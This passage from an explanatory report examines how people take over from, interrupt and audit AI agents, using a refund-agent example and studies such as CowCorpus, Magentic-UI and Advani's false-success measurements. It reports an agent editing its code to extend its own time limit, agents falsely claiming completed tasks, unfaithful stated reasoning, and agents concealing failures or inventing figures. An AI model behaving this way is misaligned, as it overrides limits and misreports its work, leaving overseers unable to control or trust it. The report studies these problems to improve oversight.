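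Patterson and colleagues did not see any incoming worker repeat information back to check it, or any team cover its topics in the same order every time. But the observers had collected their notes for other purposes, and they did not compare error rates with and without each strategy, so the study describes what experienced people do without showing which of their habits prevent accidents.

Hospitals have tried both of the missing strategies. I-PASS, a method for handing over patients at a change of shift, has five elements in a fixed order:

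- Illness severity.
- Patient summary.
- Action list.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans, which cover what might happen next and what to do about it.
- Synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming clinician restates what she has heard.

The insurer TMLT's *Patient handoffs* cites a study of nine paediatric programmes in which preventable adverse events (injuries from medical care that better care could have avoided) fell by 30% after staff received I-PASS training. This is a relative fall, so the number of injuries it represents depends on how common they were before the training.

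The study compared hospitals before and after the training, so I-PASS may not account for all of the improvement. Doctors might have gained experience, or the hospitals might have made other improvements in the same period. Hospitals also tend to introduce I-PASS with other measures, so the effect of the five elements alone is uncertain.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review by the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, found ten studies of I-PASS, two of them randomised trials. It rated the before-and-after studies at high risk of bias, and concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS improves results for patients. Most of the studies were of doctors handing over to other doctors in teaching hospitals.

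This is still better evidence than hospitals used to have. PSNet's *Signout Fallout*, a commentary on a hospital case, describes a 2013 review of 36 handoff studies, most of which relied on unvalidated staff surveys. The evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), another hospital format, is weaker than for I-PASS. AHRQ describes a review of SBAR in which ten studies measured clinical results, but none also measured whether staff communicated more clearly or followed the format, so any improvement may have had another cause.

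### Handoffs from one AI agent to another

Hospital programmes change several things at once, whereas *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) changed only what the successor was told. The successors were AI agents, which can repeat the same takeover under controlled conditions.

In each trial, one agent started to fix a reported fault in a software project, and the researchers interrupted it at a fixed point. This was after its first change to the code, after its first test result following a change, or after its first attempt to repair a failed test. They then froze the files and gave them to a second agent with one of four handoffs:

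- The original task and the files, with no history.
- The same, plus the first agent's full trace.
- The same, plus a summary in ordinary prose.
- The same, plus a structured note with fixed fields.

Every successor had instructions to treat the handoff as history and to check important claims against the files. The experiment covered 75 tasks and 181 interruption points. Three successor models, Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, made 2,172 takeovers in total.

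KC and Budathoki use *handoff debt* for the extra work a successor has to do because the handoff gave too little information. They measured it in agent events, which are the model's actions and the responses from its tools, and in prompt tokens, the units of text the model processes. They also recorded whether the finished code passed the official tests. The table gives the median number of events and the percentage of takeovers whose code passed.

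| Handoff | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full trace | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Prose summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every form of history reduced the work, cutting median events by 20% to 59% and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. The effect on success was smaller. The full trace significantly improved success for all three models, but the summaries and structured notes did so only for Devstral. These reductions don't account for the work of writing the notes.

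The formats had different weaknesses. In one task, only the successor with the full trace produced working code. In another, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the fault, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial repair. In a third task, the structured note left the test status unclear and its reader failed, while successors with the trace or the prose summary succeeded. KC and Budathoki also found that some successors trusted the first agent's interpretation too much and continued with an approach that wasn't working.

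These results show that missing information makes a handoff worse, but they do not measure how well people take over. The median opening prompt with a full trace had 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. An AI model can process the longer prompt in one go, but a person would need about an hour to read that much ordinary prose, so the full trace may well lose its advantage when a person takes over. A person may also know things about the work that no handoff contains.

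There is much less evidence about handoffs from agents to people. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second agent that watches the first for signs of failure, such as repeated actions, and then gives the task to a person with a summary of what went wrong. In Xu's test, failures fell from 124 in 512 runs to 85 in 517 runs with the second agent. But only three of those 517 runs involved a handoff, and only one of the three succeeded, so handoffs cannot explain the improvement. The average run with monitoring lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for a person to do anything.

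### Five fields for a handoff note

The studies of people and of AI agents suggest that a handoff note should state the goal, the confirmed effects, any actions the agent attempted but could not confirm, the open assumptions and the next decision. This combination is a reasonable starting point, but researchers have not tested it on people who take over from agents.

The clerk needs the *goal* because she did not start the job and cannot recall its purpose. The entry should describe the finished work. "Process refunds" is too vague, but "one refund for each of 40 customers" lets her see that three people have received too much and others have received nothing. A clear goal also helps whoever designs the note to leave out irrelevant events, as Scott and colleagues recommend.

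*Confirmed effects* are the changes the agent has made in the outside world. St. John and colleagues' results suggest listing what changed and how, so the clerk does not have to infer it. She also needs to know which work is complete. At 61 of KC and Budathoki's interruption points, the code already passed the tests. Devstral kept the code working in 77% of those cases when given only the files, and in 93% to 98% when also given some history. A clerk who does not know that the agent has paid a customer could do similar damage by paying the customer again.

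In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software copied facts from the logs, such as the changed files and the latest test result, while a model wrote the interpretation. A shop could likewise copy confirmed payments from its ledger.

*Attempted but unconfirmed actions* need their own field because the current state may not show them. Successors that had only the files needed the most events when the first agent had stopped after trying to repair a failed test. They could see the altered code but not the test result that had prompted the change. A ledger that lists completed payments but not requests awaiting confirmation has a similar gap. Patterson and colleagues list dropping or repeating work in progress among the possible consequences of a failed handoff.

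*Open assumptions* are things the agent treated as true without establishing them. In 16 handoffs at mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions, eight of them to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" A written note should answer that question in advance by separating what the ledger supports from what the agent inferred. Otherwise, a successor may accept a mistaken interpretation along with the facts.

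The *next decision* is what the clerk has to settle before she acts. When Trafton and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, 62% of their remarks about preparing for an interruption concerned what they would do when they returned, and the other 38% concerned what they had been doing. I-PASS likewise includes an action list and contingency plans. A good entry also includes the fact the decision depends on, because an instruction to pay the remaining customers would be wrong if one of those payments were already on its way.

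For the refund job, the completed note could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Each of the 40 customers on the original list receives one refund of the correct amount. |
| Confirmed effects | The ledger contains 33 payments to 30 customers. Three customers, named here, received two payments each. |
| Attempted but unconfirmed actions | The agent marked one further customer, named here, as refunded. The ledger contains no payment to him, but one may be pending. |
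| Open assumptions | The agent counted 31 customers as refunded, and the ledger supports only 30. The cause of the double payments is unknown. The agent may have retried payments or had some names on its list twice. |
| Next decision | Is a payment to the unconfirmed customer pending? If it is, wait for the result before paying him. If not, pay him along with the nine customers whom the agent had not reached. Ask a manager how to recover the three extra payments. |

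The clerk could read this in about a minute and would know about all four errors before sending any money. But the entry for confirmed effects has to come from the ledger, because if the agent filled it in from its own count, the note would repeat the summary's error.

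## How people interrupt and take over from AI agents

The refund agent had already stopped when the clerk took over. If she had stepped in on seeing it pay a customer a second time, the agent would still have been working. In a 2025 announcement that Passi and Singh quote, OpenAI told ChatGPT users they could "easily interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point". Each of these actions leaves the work in a different state.

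### Pausing, stopping, steering and taking over

*Pausing* an agent means suspending it with its plan intact so that it can resume. *Stopping* it means ending the run. *Steering* it means changing its instructions or limits, either before it starts or while it works. *Taking over its workspace* means starting to work in the browser, files or account that the agent was using.

None of these acts by itself undoes what the agent has already done. Feng and colleagues point out that a system might respond to an interruption by aborting at once or by finishing the current step, and that designers also need safe procedures for rolling work back. An agent that aborts just after sending a payment may leave that payment off its list. Finishing the step keeps the list accurate but sends the mistaken payment the clerk was trying to prevent. For refunds, the four acts might work as follows.

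| Act | Payment in progress | Refunds already made |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent finishes or cancels it, then waits. It checks the ledger again before it resumes. | They stand. |
| Stop | The agent cancels it if it can, along with any payments in the queue. The bank may still process requests it has received. | They stand, and reversing them is a separate job. |
| Steer | It may go ahead under the old instruction. | They follow the old instruction, so someone has to find and correct any that are now wrong. |
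| Take over | The agent finishes or cancels it, and loses the ability to start another, before the clerk acts. | They stand until the clerk corrects them by hand. |

Whether a shop clerk can undo an AI agent's action depends more on the action than on the button she presses. She can delete a draft, or restore a file if the system kept an earlier version. She needs the customer's or the bank's help to recover a refund, and she cannot unsend an email that a customer has read. For actions like these, requiring the agent to ask her first protects the shop better than a stop button does.

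Limits set in advance work only if the agent cannot change them. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs its own experiments. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A cap on refunds, for example, would be safer in the payment system than in the agent's instructions.

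### Four patterns of intervention in web tasks

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do when they can intervene at any moment. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did 20 web tasks with an agent, producing 400 records that form a dataset called CowCorpus. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding out what a shop would pay for a used video game, and chose ten more themselves. The agent worked in the participant's own browser and highlighted each action before carrying it out. The participant could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

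On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 actions on average and the person took 1.6. On the tasks participants chose, the agent averaged 6.1 and the person 0.9. Guo and colleagues report over 4,200 actions in total, including 1,476 by people, but these averages imply only about 500 human actions, so the total is doubtful.

People intervened to correct mistakes, to free an agent that kept repeating itself, and to deal with things it handled badly, such as drop-down menus. They also intervened because they had not fully said what they wanted. Some asked the agent to buy toothpaste, then realised they cared about the brand when they saw it choosing one. An employer who counted every intervention as an agent error would therefore overstate how often the agent failed.

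Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did, how late they did it, and how often the agent acted again afterwards:

- *Takeover* users intervened seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
- *Hands-on* users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- *Hands-off* users hardly ever intervened.
- *Collaborative* users made brief, selective interventions, usually earlier in the task, and consistently gave control back.

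The researchers set the number of groups at four, so the 20 participants averaged five per group. The patterns usefully describe these participants, but a larger study might well divide people differently.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. The more accurate of the trained models was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a program that always predicted "no intervention" would have been. Each trained model predicted only eight of the 37 interventions in the test. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the untrained models were right only 18% and 24% of the time.

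The researchers adapted versions of one model to the different styles and built them into an agent that asked for help only when it predicted that the user would want to step in. Sixteen people tried it, four from the original group and 12 newcomers. On average, they rated it 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. The average rating for whether the agent had saved them time rose from a neutral 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

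The comparison was not randomised and measured opinions rather than errors. If the adapted models missed as many interventions as the general ones, the agent often continued when a user might have wanted to stop it. Users may well prefer an agent that asks less often, even if it makes mistakes they would have caught.

CowCorpus participants were doing ordinary web tasks, without an employer's deadline or an accuracy score. They could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. A clerk with an hourly target might take over sooner because she can finish faster by hand, or leave the agent alone because she has other cases to handle.

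### How often people interrupt agents in practice

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses ordinary use of its programming agent, Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions. The agent takes about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100.

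Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent makes about 80% of those about how to do it. Someone who interrupts partway through a turn therefore has to understand a series of choices made mostly by the agent.

That analysis does not include a rate of interruption. Blockchain News reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If these rates held in four-turn sessions, a new user would interrupt about once in five sessions and an experienced user about once in three.

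Experienced users also give the agent more freedom. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports over 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions. This may explain why experienced users interrupt more. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but with approvals off they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. The higher interruption rate does not show that experienced users supervise more closely overall.

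Knowledge of the task seems to help people recover when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. But a model rated each user's expertise from the same transcripts, using signs such as whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so it may have rated some people as novices partly because their sessions went badly.

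These figures come from a company studying its own product, and they may not apply to other kinds of office work. Programmers can often run a test to find a mistake and restore an earlier version of a file. A clerk who issues refunds has fewer ways to detect an error and may not be able to reverse it.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

We also learn little from interruption rates about how people decide that something is wrong. Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory gives more detail. The laboratory's team gave agents ordinary research tasks to see whether the agents would use methods that scientists accept. Passi and Singh distinguish three kinds of oversight: steering, which in their usage covers only what the user sets up before a run; monitoring during the run; and auditing after it.

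The team discovered the substituted fruit fly, described earlier, by auditing. Auditing can take a long time even when the task is simple. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a 7,230-word log.

In one example of monitoring, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, Ryo, did a quick check by looking at a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. The two legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

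The plot could not show every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The clerk could make a similar check by comparing the number of payments with the number of customers paid. This would reveal a double payment, but not a refund of the wrong amount.

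The team did not watch its agents continuously, so this check was more like an inspection at a chosen point than live supervision. Some commercial agents do require live supervision for sensitive work. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise the agent on sites such as a bank's, but they warn that the user may not pay attention. In this mode, OpenAI's agents stop taking their regular screenshots, which protects private information but leaves fewer images to consult if something goes wrong.

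The team debated how much to tell an agent in advance. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. A shop wouldn't mind giving the agent the solution, but a clerk who has to write out every refund rule may save little time by delegating the refund.

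Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. They argue that builders mostly provide controls, such as pause buttons, and neglect what people need to know and see. Laboratory evidence supports this but may understate the difficulty, because the team's job was to find the agents' mistakes, while the refund clerk has to find them on top of her own work.

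### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no new experiment, and its argument has four main premises.

**People have to oversee agents while they run.** Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, that testing long tasks is expensive, and that people who review only the output miss errors. They answer the objection that better-trained agents will need less supervision by saying that such agents do not yet exist, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. The need for people to oversee a running agent is plausible for costly or irreversible actions, but automatic limits could replace some of that oversight,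 and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks.

Current agents make oversight too difficult. Users have to follow a lot of fast-changing information while pursuing their own goals, and repeated approval requests lead them to stop reading what they approve. The paper cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Better displays might help, as Mitchell and colleagues partly accept, but displays can't fix a reviewer's fatigue or lack of training. A convincing explanation can also make a wrong answer easier to accept.

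**Prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires.** Research has linked AI use to less critical thinking, programmers have complained that reviewing is tedious, and one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The fall in detection rates among endoscopy doctors, reported earlier, is also consistent with this claim. But the essay study did not test people supervising agents, and a difference in brain activity does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

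**Poor oversight can make later agents harder to oversee.** If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success. Agents may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them, and other work in which agents concealed failures. These findings make the feedback loop credible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility.

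The most serious objection is to the third premise. People learned when to trust search engines, and they may learn to supervise agents too. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users judge a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to think supervising agents is hard, but they do not show that people get worse at it with practice.

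Much of their evidence also concerns people who let AI do the work, not people who check it. A clerk who compares every batch with the ledger might forget how to issue a refund by hand and still become quicker at finding double payments. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is consistent with learning, although nobody knows whether they interrupted at the right moments. A much better test would be to follow supervisors for months and count how many planted errors they caught.

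Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors. Their other remedies include having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, giving them regular practice without AI, rotating them between tasks, and ending output targets that discourage careful checking. They warn that an employer could use data on reviewers' attention to evaluate their performance. For example, a clerk who missed a planted double payment might get a warning instead of a break.

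### Handing the work back

A takeover may end with a *handback*, in which the person returns control to the agent. CowCorpus recorded whether people handed control back, but the reported results do not show how well the agent worked afterwards. Even a helpful intervention can leave an automated system less able to continue. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) found this with a simulated drone in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*.

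The drone had to reach a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. Its sensors gave incomplete information, so its navigation program relied on a memory of earlier observations. During an override, a substitute pilot, usually another program, chose the turns. The navigation program kept updating its memory with observations from a flight it was no longer steering.

Conrad and colleagues ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. They counted how often the drone succeeded without the override but failed with it. They excluded collisions during the override or within 1.5 seconds of handback. A hostile substitute controller that steered towards other aircraft caused such failures in 25% of pairs after one second of control and 30% after two. A substitute that only tried to keep the drone away from other aircraft still caused failures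 in about 18% of pairs.

In a separate test, one long override led to failure more often than several shorter ones. A single two-second override led to failure in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four half-second overrides and about 35% for three one-second overrides, even though the latter lasted three seconds in total.

Part of the harm came from the drone's changed position and part from the program's memory. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted flight without moving the drone, and collisions increased by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when control returned to the program made the harm worse, because the program also lost information it needed.

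The program did better when it received a signal that something else had replaced its action and a record of the action it had proposed. Three designs that used this information reduced collisions after handback from 15% of pairs to between 4% and 6%. Conrad and colleagues also had one human operator intervene once per flight, for 40 flights with each design. The failure rate was about 65% with the standard program and 21% to 25% with the new designs. These figures are preliminary because they come from only one operator.

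An office agent that uses a language model keeps much of its working memory as text, so the drone's exact problem may not occur, but a similar one could. If the clerk pauses the refund agent, pays two customers by hand and lets it resume with a list that still shows both as unpaid, the agent may pay them again. If she erases its memory instead, it may have no record of the refunds it has already made.

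She should therefore tell the agent what she changed and have it reread the ledger before it makes another payment. She should also check its first few payments after she returns control. The shop should record when she returned control and what she told the agent, or a reviewer may be unable to tell whether she or the agent caused a later double payment.

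## Reading the record of what an agent did

Suppose that, a week after the refund job, a customer complains to the shop that they have had no refund. The clerk's manager wants to know whose mistake it was. He can look at the payment ledger, the agent's trace and the agent's summary, but they do not fully agree.

### Three sources that can disagree

The ledger is an event record from the payment system, and the agent's language model wrote the summary. In the trace, the tool calls and replies are copies of messages that the agent's software sent and received, but the stated reasons between them are text that the model generated, like the summary.

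A trace can therefore contradict itself. It might show a payment request for the missing customer, then an error message from the payment system, then the sentence "Refund issued, moving to the next customer." The error message matches the ledger, so the sentence is wrong, and so is the summary that repeats it. A manager who skims the trace for plain English will read that sentence and miss the error message.

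Which source to use depends on the question.

| Question | Best source | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who received money, and how much? | The ledger | It does not show what the shop owed. For that, the manager needs the orders. |
| Which of the 42 payments did the agent make? | Payment requests in the trace, matched with times in the ledger | The ledger alone has the clerk's name on every payment. |
| Why did three customers receive two payments? | Tool calls and replies in the trace | They can distinguish a retry from a name that was on the list twice, if the software kept them. |
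| Why did the agent count an unpaid customer as refunded? | The trace, for clues | The stated reasons may not be the real cause. |
| What did the agent tell the clerk when it stopped? | The summary she saw | It is poor evidence about the payments themselves. |

The last question matters if the clerk has to defend herself, so the shop should keep the summary she saw. The agent may write a different one if asked again. An event record can also mislead if it leaves out pending payments or if the agent can edit it.

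*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a disagreement from a test of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

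### False reports of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents wrongly claim to have finished, mainly using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of AI models. A program compared the final database with what the task required, so the test did not depend on the agent's account. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. Advani identified the claims by searching for set phrases, and a human check of 200 cases confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

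False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, or about one in ten of all conversations in those settings. In telecoms it made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer there could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, but Advani says more settings are needed to establish the cause.

An agent may report success without having assessed the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move around and handle objects, found that some agents reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end a run, but their behaviour alone could not show which.

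Asking another AI model to read the conversation is not a reliable check. Advani tested five models as judges and scored how well they separated false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple program trained on word patterns in labelled conversations scored 0.83. Advani recommends using such programs to choose which cases a person should check.

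Even a complete ledger may not show whether the agent followed the rules. Advani describes research by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of apparently successful runs on a customer-service test involved violations such as skipped policy checks. The ledger may show a refund for the correct amount even though the agent never checked that the customer was entitled to it. The manager needs the tool calls in the trace to see whether the agent made that check.

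### Do stated reasons match what produced the answer?

A model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews tests of this by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025. Researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models often based their answer on it without mentioning it in their reasoning. The review also cites a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that a model may keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

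However, 2025 research by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx suggests that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A refund agent that uses a written list to keep track of 40 customers probably depends on that list. A sentence explaining why the agent skipped someone may have had no effect on what it did, so the manager should treat that sentence as a possible explanation and check it against the tool calls.

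Even when the reasoning affects the answer, readers may not see how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied reasoning that two models wrote while solving simple maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the removed one had influenced it. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. Across 50 questions, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

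This test is narrow, because a reader could follow the argument perfectly well and still choose the wrong sentence. In one sample question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate stated that fact, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model wrote something different next when that remark was removed. The original problem also gave the length of a sprint, so removing a repetition of it need not change anything. But the manager has a similar difficulty, because he wants to know what caused the agent's action, and he may not learn that from a sensible argument in the trace.

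### What readers miss in a standard trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants in the first study were familiar with agents but had not used Magentic-UI. Magentic-UI's trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants could also watch the browser live and take it over.

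They ran three tasks at once. The researchers left out attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults, and counted how often the person and agent together ended with a wrong result.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

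The errors were small but changed the answer. In most of the wrong recipe results, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although the heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the youth price, so it made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed that.

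Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Others knowingly accepted a flaw. One who received five of the six tuna recipes thought that was "probably good enough". An incomplete result may be acceptable when the task is finding recipes, but not when it is issuing refunds.

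### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tested three ways to summarise a trace. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part before. Participants imagined returning to a task the agent had finished, and judged whether its answer was correct. The full trace was available beside each summary.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The *citation* display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots.
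- The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family did not want guest passes.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

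The percentages in the second column represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the ranking.

The most common reason participants accepted a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they might have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer. The agent followed the steps a careful person would, opening the aquarium's website, finding the prices and comparing the totals, but it invented the youth price. The flowchart made the plan easy to follow but could hide errors in how the agent carried it out.

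Supporting evidence could mislead participants too. Some trusted an answer because the display showed a source for each criterion they had thought of, and some did not open all the screenshots. But participants also used the process to find mistakes, so hiding it was not a solution. With the specification, some could not tell how the pieces fitted together, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

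A refund agent's plan might be to open each order, calculate the amount, send the payment and record the result. This sensible plan would look the same whether the agent paid each of the 40 customers once or paid three of them twice.

### The final interface

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers made the annotations by hand.

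Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

The researchers reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The interval in the last column is the 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data.

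| Outcome | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, both from accepting answers that were correct. The published averages imply that participants rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface, and that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each.

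Making readers more confident when they have missed an error is a serious drawback, because confident readers have less reason to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The annotations followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick if the trace wrongly indicated that the agent had met it. In the refund job, "each customer has received one refund" could get a green tick for the same reason. The tick should come from the ledger, like the confirmed effects in a handoff note.

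In this sample of 12, experienced users missed errors that changed the answer, and several independently explained that the process had seemed reasonable. This shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is among office workers. The study also cannot rule out an effect of the interface on accuracy, because the interval includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

The time saving is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations seem to treat every judgement as independent, although the same person made several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

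### Readers who already know that the run failed

Two other studies in 2026 gave more encouraging results. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, March 2026) tested a system that turns the trace of a failed programming agent into a report with a diagram of the run, an explanation of the root cause and suggested fixes. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failures, one with the raw trace, one with the trace and a general AI model's explanation, and one with the new report.

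| Group and measure | Raw trace | General AI explanation | New report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Developers: root cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical: time to understand | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Non-technical: root cause identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Developers understood failures 2.8 times faster with the report than with the raw trace. But the report named the root cause they had to identify, so the study partly measured whether they could find that cause in the report and repeat it. The system had classified 26 of 32 failures correctly, and Joshi does not say how well developers did when its explanation was wrong. The paper is also inconsistent, counting one planning failure among the 32 in one place and putting planning failures at 43.8% in another.

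*XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for workflows involving several agents. The tool turns the logs into a flowchart, lets users comment on each step, and has an AI model score the results. Eight people from the researchers' organisation used it to improve a badly designed web page and a section of academic writing. They rated it above a combination of raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool, and the flowchart was their favourite feature. The study measured only opinions, but the researchers plan to add measures such as the time taken to find errors.

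Participants in both studies were working on failures, since Joshi selected failed runs and Wang and colleagues set up their workflows to produce poor results. A reader who knows that something went wrong has to find the faulty step, and she won't stop looking just because the plan is sensible. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, readers had to decide whether there was an error at all. They could accept the answer at any point, and a reasonable process was a reason to do so. This difference may also be why a flowchart was popular in one setting and did badly in the other.

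Another difference between the studies is that Joshi's report stated the cause of the failure, while a display based on an agent's trace could repeat the agent's mistake. Neither Joshi nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared readers who knew of a failure with readers who had the same display but did not know, so their studies do not show how much that knowledge helps.

Noticing an error may be even harder in ordinary work. Half the answers in the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies were wrong, whereas agents failed in about 18% of Advani's customer-service conversations. When errors are rarer, a reader who accepts everything is right more often. Once the unpaid customer complains, the manager knows there is an error to find. Before the complaint, the clerk had only a plausible summary, so she needed a routine check against the ledger more than a better explanation of the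 trace.

### After-Action Review

A reader can also follow a fixed procedure instead of browsing the record. The United States Army developed After-Action Review in the 1970s to discuss training exercises, and hospitals and fire services later adopted it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it so that one person, guided by a facilitator, can assess an agent. It has seven steps:

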